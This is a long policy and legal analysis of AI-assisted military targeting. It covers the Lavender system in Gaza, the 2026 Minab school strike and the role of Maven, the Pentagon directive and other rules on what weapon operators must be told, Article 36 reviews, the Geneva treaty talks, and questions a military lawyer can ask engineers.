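Time was short partly because of a decision about staffing. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If a careful check took ten minutes, thirty people could finish in the same 26 days. A large military could find thirty reviewers, though ten minutes might still be too short for some cases.

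An attack on a man whose name had been approved could still be unlawful. The officers said that a second program alerted them when a marked man entered his family home, and that the military sometimes bombed the house hours later without checking that he was still there. They also said that in the early weeks the military accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. A reviewer who knew only that the target was male could not tell who else was in the house.

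The Israeli military denied much of this, saying that it did not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently to confirm that an attack would be lawful. Part of the disagreement may be about words, since a database that combines sources could also rate each person. But the two accounts also conflict on whether analysts actually examined each target independently, which is a question of fact.

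Later evidence supports parts of the officers' account. The Guardian reported that in a 2023 lecture an Israeli intelligence commander described using machine learning to find unknown members of armed groups from known ones. This makes it hard to accept a flat denial that such tools existed, though the commander also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

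In August 2025 The Guardian and +972 reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so the named fighters made up about 17 per cent of the total. The military disputed the figures, and the list would omit unidentified fighters. The comparison also covers every kind of attack, so it cannot show how often Lavender was wrong or how long anyone spent checking a name.

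### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In March, Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilian deaths and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) at least 175 deaths. The most recent figure, from late November, is 156 civilians dead, including 120 children, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

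The school had once shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show them together in 2013, and show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school in 2016. According to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the new entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and an outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. American records continued to describe the building as a naval facility.

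An American analyst noticed the changes and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

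This weakness was already known in 2020, when the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The official database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it, and its automated replacement is years late. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

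The old data that many accounts blame for the strike may have been the building's label rather than the images of it. According to The Decoder, The New York Times reported that the military used seven-year-old images. Images from about 2019 should already have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the play area, so if the report is right, they were recent enough to raise doubts. Someone had to compare them with older images, or at least ask why a naval facility had a playground. To reveal the problem, a display would have needed to show both the date of the latest image and the date when a person last confirmed what the building was.

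The quality of the data probably varied with what intelligence agencies had been asked to watch. The New York Times (2026) reported that President Trump had made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency had historically concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. Planners therefore used a part of the target list that analysts had given less attention. An average error rate for the whole list, if anyone had calculated one, could have made the naval entries look more accurate than they were.

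### Who needed each piece of information

The military had chosen the Minab base in advance, so nobody had to identify it in seconds. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual procedure, based on interviews with former military leaders. US Central Command keeps a list of targets compiled over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that comparison for Minab.

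The Decoder describes another check, an optional one called target vetting, which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but whether it vetted them is also unclear.

In July, CNN cited three sources who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials ignored them for "expediency". The sources said that ignoring them contributed directly to the strike. Analysts had been unable to update all the information before the war began. Central Command did not respond when The New Arab asked about the report.

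| Information | Where it was | Who needed it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fence, separate entrance and play area | Satellite images, some of them public | Analysts responsible for the building's entry | The entry still described a naval facility |
| The analyst's note of 2019 | A tool with no link to the target database | Target developers, lawyers and commanders | It never reached commanders |
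| Public evidence of a school | The internet, including Iranian business listings | Reviewers in the last two days | It did not lead to a correction |
| Warnings that intelligence was out of date | The target-development platform | Officials approving the target list | They ignored the warnings, according to CNN's sources |

The note was evidence about this building and would have given anyone who read it a specific reason to stop. A warning that an entry is old gives a reason to look again but doesn't indicate what someone might find. If a large share of the entries carried the same warning, it would have done little to distinguish the school from the others. Officials might then have come to see the warnings as routine, which would explain their decision but not excuse it.

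The note was more reliable, but the warnings were easier to act on. If the tool had been linked to the database, the building's entry would have included both a prompt to check it and the reason for checking. The law already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and reading a note that a colleague wrote seven years earlier takes little effort.

Checking the targets again would have taken a lot of work but was probably possible. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour per target, re-verifying them all would have taken about 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. Planners could also have left the unverified buildings until the second or third day. An enemy can move ships and people away after the first attack, but that is a weaker reason to strike immediately when nobody has confirmed a building's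 use for years.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI for targeting, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that the targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was hard to find people for the jobs. Commanders have a duty to check their intelligence, but that duty is harder to fulfil when an armed force has lost its specialists.

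### What part the software played

The main American targeting software in the war was Palantir's Maven Smart System. It combines satellite images, radar, drone video and intelligence reports, and lets staff plan a strike in one program. It can suggest targets and help rank ways of attacking them. Large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, search and summarise documents within it. Stanley (2026) testified to the House Armed Services Committee that Maven had cut the time needed to synchronise targeting in Central Command's region from weeks to hours. According to the commentary *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

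Whether Maven recommended the school is disputed. Albergotti's sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the people who built the target list. They said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas this compound had probably been on the list for years. In March, The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI was responsible. The newspaper added that Claude does not create targets directly but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

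Other accounts give the software a larger role. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. O'Connor writes that news reports citing American officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Neither account establishes that the software suggested the school as a target, although the school could well have been among the 1,000.

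The two explanations are compatible. If Maven took the naval label from the database and proposed the building because of it, people made the original mistake and the software passed it on. A commander who could not see where the recommendation came from might then have taken it as confirmation of the database entry it was based on.

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can take in more information than people and even an internet search might have found the school. Some targeting experts want software to check targets automatically against services such as Google Maps and flag possible schools for a person to examine. This is a good idea, but it depends on an armed force choosing to use software that way. Maven was available in February, and the school remained a target. Another flag also wouldn't help much if officials treated it as they reportedly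 treated the warnings.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features in AI tools, "so they don't get them". He also said civilian casualties often came from false assumptions nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can speed up these errors.

Maven could more plausibly have contributed by speeding up the preparation of strikes, whatever it recommended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window in which to review intelligence. A force that prepares strikes faster could use the hours it saves for checking or for more targets. The number of targets struck on the first day suggests that the United States mostly did the latter. No published evidence shows how long anyone spent reviewing the school.

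Maven had a clearer role in an earlier mistake. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was directed at the compound when Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. A survivor later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians and has not released the results of a second review.

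The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander needed to know who was in it. The vehicle may have seemed more suspicious than it was because the software had found it after people had overlooked it. Shabibi found that civilian harm increased in Somalia after the military introduced Maven there too, in 2017. The number of strikes that used the software remains classified, so the increase could have other causes, such as a larger number of strikes.

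### The unpublished inquiry and the September hearing

An official inquiry could settle several of these questions, including whether anyone vetted the target and who recommended striking the school. The US military opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the military at fault. Egypt Independent reported that investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official attributed the later delay to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

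Others suspected that the delay was political. In June senators tried to withhold Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted the report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to expect publication before the 3 November elections, although the document had been almost finished for months. On 26 November, after the elections, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings. Almost everything known about the note and the warnings therefore comes from unnamed officials speaking to journalists. The separate accounts agree well, but some may come from the same few people.

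On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a congressional hearing in Washington that human approval may not be enough to give people control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their concern that software could propose targets faster than people could confirm they were genuine. The critics offered testimony rather than measurements, but the Minab strike gives their concern some support. Under the normal procedure, analysts, lawyers, reviewers and a commander would all have had a chance to remove the school from the list, and each could have approved it in good faith by relying on the same entry.

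A House bill described in Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. This might not have helped at Minab, because the faulty database entry might have counted as a non-AI source.

### Which remedy fits which failure

Before the Kabul strike, people drew the wrong conclusion from good data. If the officers' account is right, reviewers of the Gaza strikes had too little time and evidence to draw their own conclusions. At Minab, information that contradicted the label had existed for years but never reached the people who chose the targets. A change that would have prevented one of these failures might not have prevented the others.

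| Change | Kabul | Gaza | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| More time for each target | Little help after eight hours of watching | Useful if reviewers could also open the underlying intelligence | Useful only if someone took a new look at the building |
| A person assigned to look for an innocent explanation | Probably the most useful change | Hardly possible in 20 seconds | Could have led to an internet search |
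| Linked databases | Might have identified the aid organisation's office | Would not reveal how the software reached its rating | Would have delivered the 2019 note |
| No recommendation until required checks are complete | Hard to apply when an attack seems imminent | Would have forced a slower pace | Would have held back an unverified entry |

Withholding a recommendation until the checks are complete looks like the strongest safeguard for fixed targets, because it does not depend on a busy person noticing a warning. It would have to be hard to override, since the officials who ignored the warnings to save time would have had the same reason to switch it off. When the target is a moving car that may carry a bomb, people could die during the delay, but someone can still argue for the innocent explanation in the time available.

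An armed force also has to find out which kind of failure it has. Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one "checks the answer afterwards". The US military defended the Kabul strike for more than two weeks, until journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake in Minab had happened. In Gaza, the Israeli military reportedly checked several hundred names manually before relying on Lavender. Checking a comparable sample of the people it later attacked, along with the evidence reviewers had seen and the time they had spent, would show whether the review caught any of the mistakes.

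## Rules on what an operator must be told, 2012 to December 2026

More than thirteen years before a missile hit the school at Minab, the US military had a written rule on what weapon operators should see. The rule covers weapons but not the separate software and databases that staff use to choose targets.

### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It binds the Department of Defense and its forces when they design, buy, test or use such weapons. The department can rewrite it without Congress's approval because it isn't a statute. The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) restates the directive's central requirement, that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the directive does not define "appropriate".

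So that operators can make informed decisions about targets, the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, give "transparent feedback on system status" and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2012 version had "traceable" instead of "transparent". The older word was arguably better for an operator who wants to know where a label came from, but both words apply only to the system's status. The 2023 version also adds an example of a clear interface, one that shows which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform, much as Bainbridge had asked in 1983.

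Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new definition of an autonomous weapon drops the word "human" before "operator". The omission changes little, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The bigger weakness is that "system status" concerns the machine rather than the target. An operator may learn that the camera works, the weapon is armed and the radio link is up, but not that the "military truck" on the screen could be a civilian lorry. Of the three kinds of information that Chen and colleagues proposed, the clause clearly covers only part of the first, the system's current state. It does not mention the system's reasons or its uncertainty.

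Another clause requires a weapon's technology and data sources to be transparent to "relevant personnel", who must also be able to audit and explain them. Paul Scharre, who annotated the directive for the think tank CNAS (2023), noted that this was new and linked it to the spread of neural networks since 2012. The requirement could help an operator, but the "relevant personnel" might equally be engineers who examine the software years before anyone uses it.

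The directive covers limits better. A weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The armed services must also train operators and commanders to understand the limits of a system's autonomy under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. A truck detector's poor performance in haze would belong in that training, but the clause doesn't require the system to warn the operator when haze arrives.

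Some weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second stage the officials must verify that interfaces and training "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. This is the directive's most demanding test of an interface, but many weapons are exempt from approval. The exemptions cover weapons that attack only what an operator has selected, and supervised systems that engage objects rather than people to defend bases or crewed ships against sudden attacks. The second exemption would cover most uses of Patriot and Aegis. These two systems, whose crews shot down civilian or friendly aircraft in 1988 and 2003, would therefore probably not have needed this approval, although the directive's general clause on interfaces would have applied to them.

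In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the clause on interfaces.

The directive covers only weapon systems. Its interface clause therefore applies to software that searches a road for missile launchers if the software is part of a weapon that proposes vehicles to its operator. If the same software runs on an intelligence analyst's computer and someone copies the coordinates into a missile, the clause appears not to apply to the analyst's screen, even though the analyst and the operator need the same facts about the vehicle.

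*Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close the gap, but it might cover so much ordinary software that reviewers could not examine any of it properly. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. A narrower rule covering any screen from which a person nominates or approves a target would probably be enough for operators.

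On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, so a revised text may have replaced the 2023 wording since early September. During the update, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been "in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is true only loosely, because the directive also provides a procedure for approving weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

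### Rules that reach beyond weapons

Britain's rule is broader because it covers military uses of AI in general, including software that only recommends targets. The Ministry of Defence published it in November 2024 as JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. A JSP, or Joint Service Publication, contains policy that the ministry and the armed forces have to follow. JSP 936 puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. Under one of them, the relevant people must have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and designers must build in ways to give them that understanding.

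This principle is more useful to an operator than the American clause on status because it covers "outputs". A label such as "military truck, 0.95" is an output, and nobody can properly understand it without knowing what the 0.95 is a percentage of. But "appropriate" again doesn't specify how much understanding is required. One project team could decide that operators need the base rate, and another that a coloured symbol and a day's training are enough.

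In 2023, the United States also launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than fifty states have endorsed. Under the declaration, states should train users of military AI to understand its limitations and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The declaration covers decision-support systems but is not legally binding.

### How a legal review works

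Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does bind the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol. They must review any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, sets out how a reviewer does this:

1. Decide whether the thing is a new weapon, means or method of warfare, so that Article 36 applies.
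2. Check whether a specific rule prohibits or restricts it.
3. If none does, check it against general rules, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.
4. Approve it, reject it, or approve it on conditions.

The reviewer considers how people would normally use the weapon, rather than every way they might misuse it. A committee or a single official can do the review. A state that buys a weapon has to do its own review, and cannot rely on the manufacturer's opinion or another country's review.

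The review can overlook the operator's screen at the second and third steps. No treaty bans a display that hides uncertainty. The general rules apply to attacks, and whether a particular attack is lawful depends mostly on what the commander knows at the time. A lawyer could reasonably conclude that the missile can hit what its operator aims at, that the operator will apply the law, and that the weapon is therefore lawful. The review would then rely on the operator's judgement even though no one had examined what the operator will see.

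Lawyers reviewing a weapon can also examine the operator's display. Buchan treats sensors and software as part of a weapon system when they are critical to carrying out an attack, and an operator's display would often meet that test. The Netherlands and Switzerland have taken the same approach to a targeting sensor that forms part of a missile system. But the reviewer still has to consider that the display could make an attack unlawful.

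AI makes the operator more important but also harder to rely on. Buchan lists four difficulties: developers can't always explain a neural network's output, the training data may be poor, a system that keeps learning may change, and an enemy may tamper with the system or deceive it. If engineers can't satisfy the reviewer on these, he suggests conditions such as purely defensive use, use only in stable surroundings, or direct human control at all times. But when nobody can explain the software, human control is a weak safeguard if the operator sees only the software's conclusion.

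A later change to the screen may also escape review. Buchan thinks a state must repeat the review after a material change but need not review a weapon continuously throughout its life. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons from their inception through their time in service. A lawyer might see moving altitude from a large screen to a small one as a minor software update, although the Vincennes crew had to cope with much the same arrangement. It would be safer to treat a change as material if it alters what operators can find out before they attack.

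### Whether targeting software counts

For software that only recommends targets, much depends on how "means of warfare" is defined. Buchan uses a common definition that covers equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He concludes that Lavender and two related Israeli systems are means of warfare because they help people find targets, even though people make the final decision. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate doesn't meet the definition.

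He draws on a 2017 study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They wrote that a surveillance system needs a legal review if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". On this reading, a state that has joined the protocol should review a system like Maven. The United States hasn't joined. It conducts legal reviews as a matter of policy, and only of weapons and weapon systems. Its lawyers could therefore decide that Maven is neither, unless they considered it an integral part of the weapons it supports.

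Israel, which hasn't joined either, has called legal reviews "the best instrument" for making sure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare. Critics sometimes underrate the case for relying on existing reviews. Article 36 can reasonably be read to cover targeting software. It applies from the first study of a weapon onwards and requires a check against all the international law that binds the state. Reviewers can attach any conditions they think necessary. A new treaty might take a decade to agree and still achieve less than these reviews.

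In Buchan's proposal, the reviewer could turn a weapon's test results into a checklist for commanders. He imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes civilians from combatants accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The checklist would give commanders the tested conditions, which the American interface clause does not guarantee.

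However, states rarely seem to use the power they have. A 2019 count cited by Buchan found fewer than twenty states known to review new weapons, and a 2015 SIPRI study by Boulanin found that the vast majority had no procedure for doing so. Most reviews are secret, so outsiders can't tell whether reviewers examined the operator's screen. A checklist may also be included in the commander's operating procedures but never reach the operator who notices a change in conditions, such as rain.

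### The Senate bill

On 10 June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and try to give the phrase some content. Systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and intervene or stop them;
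- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The last two items are the most relevant to an operator's judgement. "Monitoring data" could mean a battery level or the image a label is based on, and "adequate" doesn't specify which. The records of target selection would contain much of what an operator needs, including which data the system used. But a system could comply fully by storing those records for investigators, without showing them to an operator before an attack.

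The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If operators reported every wrong target they rejected, the military could begin to work out how often its systems are wrong in use, though it would also need to count the correct recommendations. The office that would check whether weapons work as expected may struggle to do this additional work, because a proposal would cut its budget by two-thirds.

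The bill, unlike the directive, covers more than weapons. NOTUS reports that the bill would forbid the military from planning attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement, though the text doesn't specify what that judgement would involve. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the directive, told NOTUS that a law putting people at the centre of decisions to use force was a good example of where Congress could make a difference.

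The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June. The committee approved it, but its clauses will become law only if both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

### The talks in Geneva

A treaty could bind many countries at once. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposed text.

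The May 2025 version of the government experts' working text called for human judgement and control suited to the context, and for limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. Those limits are mainly for a commander to set before switching a weapon on. To set them sensibly, the commander needs to know how the weapon will behave within them, but a limit on area or duration doesn't itself provide that information.

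In October 2026 Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru proposed that states negotiate on autonomous weapons for fifteen days in each of the next two years and complete a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries had wanted a draft a year earlier and that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on the subject in October. Halfway through the conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

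The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a weaker decision. States agreed to begin developing an instrument but did not decide whether it would be legally binding. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, the mandate is "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The Guardian blamed Russian objections for the failure to agree on a treaty, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) named both Russia and the United States. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to draft the text.

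The mandate therefore creates no duty to inform operators. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets themselves, so even a binding protocol might not cover software such as Lavender or Maven. States have time to include detailed rules on what operators must be told, but each added detail gives a reluctant government another reason to object.

### One decision at activation, or one for each attack

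The vague wording leaves open when a person must exercise judgement. Some governments and lawyers think a commander can make one informed decision when activating a weapon and then let it attack several targets. Others think a person has to judge every attack. In 2013 the campaign group Article 36, named after the treaty provision, began calling for meaningful human control over individual attacks.

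The American directive accepts decisions made when a weapon is activated, but it distinguishes them from an operator's choice of a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A tank model does not count as such a group, so a weapon that searches for and attacks any tank of that model is selecting its own targets.

Supporters of making the decision when the system is activated can point out that the best information and advice are available then. A commander planning an operation has hours, a legal adviser and a staff, whereas an operator approving the thirtieth target of the day may have only seconds. If thirty missiles approach a ship at once, it could be sunk while an operator is still approving shots one by one. Approving each attack can also become a formality, as the Israeli officers said it did in Gaza.

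The commander needs a forecast. Suppose a weapon may attack military trucks on a road for six hours, 400 civilian vehicles pass each hour, and it mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a military truck. If it has enough ammunition, the expected number of wrong attacks is:

400 vehicles per hour × 6 hours × 0.001 = 2.4

Restricting the weapon to one hour at night, when only 20 civilian vehicles pass, lowers the expected number of wrong attacks to 0.02. If haze raises the error rate to one in a hundred, the expected number is 24 for the six-hour operation and 0.2 for the night operation. The commander therefore needs to know the error rate in the expected conditions, how much civilian traffic there will be, and how the weapon will respond if either changes. A confidence score for one truck would not help, because nobody has seen the trucks yet.

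One argument for judging each attack separately is that much can change after activation. A gunner may surrender, or a bus may stop beside the target. The duty to cancel an attack continues after launch if someone can still stop it, and the forecast cannot show that a bus has arrived. Proportionality is even harder to judge in advance, because harm to civilians depends on who is near the target at the time.

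Buchan gives an example that supports this side, although he uses it to make a different point. A soldier who hears rustling and fires blindly into a wood has probably made an indiscriminate attack, but probably not if the soldier is crossing enemy territory and intelligence reports have warned of a planned ambush from that wood. The shots are the same in both cases, and only the soldier's knowledge differs. A commander who activates a weapon for six hours can't have that kind of knowledge about each later target.

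An operator who judges each attack needs to see the picture of the target, its age, the other possible explanations for it, who is nearby and how many seconds remain. The weapon must also hold fire if its link to the operator fails. Judging each attack is often more practical than it sounds. If five military trucks pass each hour on the road in the example, and the weapon detects them all, it will propose about 32 targets in six hours, including mistaken ones. One operator would have about eleven minutes for each if they arrived evenly, but a convoy could present ten at once.

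The better rule seems to depend on the target and its surroundings. A ship's crew under missile attack in open water can make an informed decision when it activates the system, because few civilians are nearby and nothing else behaves like an incoming missile. The airliner near the Vincennes shows that civilians can still be present at sea. On a road with civilian traffic, or wherever a person's intent decides whether an attack is lawful, a forecast can't replace looking at the target.

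A combined rule could keep the commander's decision valid only while its stated assumptions hold, and require the weapon to stop and report when one fails. The directive already provides for this when a weapon cannot keep to the intended time, area or other operational limits. Extending that provision expressly to visibility and civilian traffic would be harder, because the weapon would need sensors that can detect changes in them.

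### Information that no rule yet requires

The table compares what an operator needs with the closest rule. The British principle on understanding outputs is broad enough to cover every need in the table, but it does not specifically mention any of them.

| Information | Nearest rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The picture or recording behind a label | "Adequate monitoring data" in the Senate bill | Whether this includes the original evidence |
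| The time of the observation | None specific | Whether the operator sees it at all |
| Where each item came from | The directive's clause on transparent data sources | Whether the operator is among the "relevant personnel" |
| Other possible explanations | None specific | Whether the system may show a single label |
| A probability and its base rate | None specific | Whether the operator gets either figure |
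| How often similar labels were right | The directive's testing requirements | Whether the results reach the operator |
| The tested conditions | Training under the directive; conditions set by a legal review | Whether a warning appears when conditions change |
| Failed sensors and checks nobody made | The directive's clause on system status | Whether "status" includes missing checks |
| The time left to decide | None specific | How many seconds are enough |

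Rule-makers have some reason not to require this whole list on every screen. Experiments found no benefit from showing operators the age of a report, and accurate confidence labels did not always help either. A treaty that required a confidence score in 2026 could keep a useless number on navies' displays for decades.

The rules could instead require a result. The directive already requires officials to verify that some interfaces "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. The Pentagon could define that demonstration as an exercise in which trained operators review realistic targets, including a few wrong ones, and require the services to report how many wrong targets the operators approved. It could apply the same test to targeting software without first deciding whether the software is a weapon.

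## Questions for a military lawyer to put to engineers now

No rule yet requires armed forces to report how many wrong targets their operators approve. A lawyer reviewing a system has to ask the people who built it what its operators can see, and several lists of questions already exist. The longest comes from CNA, a research organisation that advises the US military. Its analysts drew 565 "risk elements" from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. They wrote each one as a question, so that procurement staff could turn it into a requirement and commanders could use it to check for risks. The list is thorough but too long to cover in one meeting.

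*Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists what legislators should ask the Defense Department about its use of AI for targeting and its protections against civilian harm. House Democrats had already asked Defense Secretary Hegseth in March whether, and at what point, people review what AI produces, according to the news site Common Dreams. They also asked whether the military had used AI to identify the school at Minab as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. A truthful "yes" to the last question could have been worthless, because people reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. A lawyer who can talk to the engineers should ask to see the screen or the test result.

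The taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues helps show what engineers tend to leave out. They collected 361 written requirements for teams of people and robots from 14 sources, including NASA, aviation and industrial standards, and sorted them into 21 kinds. They then tested the scheme on 448 requirements from 19 other sources, and 412 fitted. Only three requirements in the first collection, and none in the second, dealt with warning the user that a problem was beyond what a decision aid could handle. The first collection had 11 requirements for recovering from a failure, and the second had one.

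Fifty-eight of the 448 came from defence. Eleven of those concerned the range of control between manual and automatic, but none covered either of these gaps. The 58 came from only two sources, so they can't show that weapons makers generally neglect the subject. Still, the same gaps appeared in two separate collections, so a lawyer with limited time would do well to start with them.

Suppose a country that has joined Additional Protocol I wants to buy a patrol drone. The drone flies along a supply road with a daylight camera, a thermal camera and one missile. Its software looks for pickup trucks with a heavy gun mounted in the back, and compares number plates with a database of vehicles that analysts have linked to an armed group. When the software flags a pickup, an operator sees an alert and decides whether to attack. The country's lawyer could find out most of what that operator will and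 won't know by asking twelve questions.

### Evidence

*1. What can the system not sense?* The law forbids attacks on people who are surrendering and gives medical vehicles special protection, so it matters whether the operator would recognise either. Letendre, in a question about perceptual space, asks what the sensors can detect. Asking what they can't detect is better, because a supplier can't answer by reading from a brochure. For the drone, a good answer is that only the thermal camera works after dark, and that it can't read number plates, see under a tarpaulin or reliably show a red cross on a door. If the supplier evades the question by listing the sensors and their ranges, the lawyer can ask what an ambulance looks like on the screen at night.

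*2. Which databases feed it, and how old is each item?* The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies to old records as well as live video. A good answer includes each database, the office that maintains it, and the date a person last confirmed each entry. The drone's database might hold 1,200 number plates, including 300 that nobody has confirmed for over a year. Some of those 300 vehicles will have new owners.

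The supplier may reply that the data refreshes every 15 minutes, but that is only how often the drone copies the database, and each copy can repeat a seven-year-old mistake. Or the supplier may say that the database isn't part of the weapon. In the United States, the House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would weaken that excuse by having the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

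*3. Where would a contrary report appear?* The duty to cancel a mistaken attack depends on the operator finding out about the mistake. They won't if the report is in a program they never open, like the analyst's note about Minab. Engineers will probably answer that analysts can add comments, but that doesn't explain who reads them. A good answer describes a trial in which someone on a foot patrol reports that a pickup belongs to a water company, and engineers time how long the report takes to appear beside that pickup on the operator's screen. If it never appears, the lawyer has found a fault that testing the cameras would not have revealed.

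### Confidence

*4. What does the score mean?* The law protects people whose status is in doubt, and an operator can't tell how much doubt a score of 0.94 leaves without knowing what it measures. A good answer gives counts, such as how many of the pickups that scored above 0.9 on this kind of road were checked, and how many turned out to have a gun. The answer "It's the model's confidence" only repeats the label. The lawyer should also ask what the score leaves out. Even a perfect score for "pickup with a gun" can't show whose gun it is, and allied forces and local police may drive armed pickups too.

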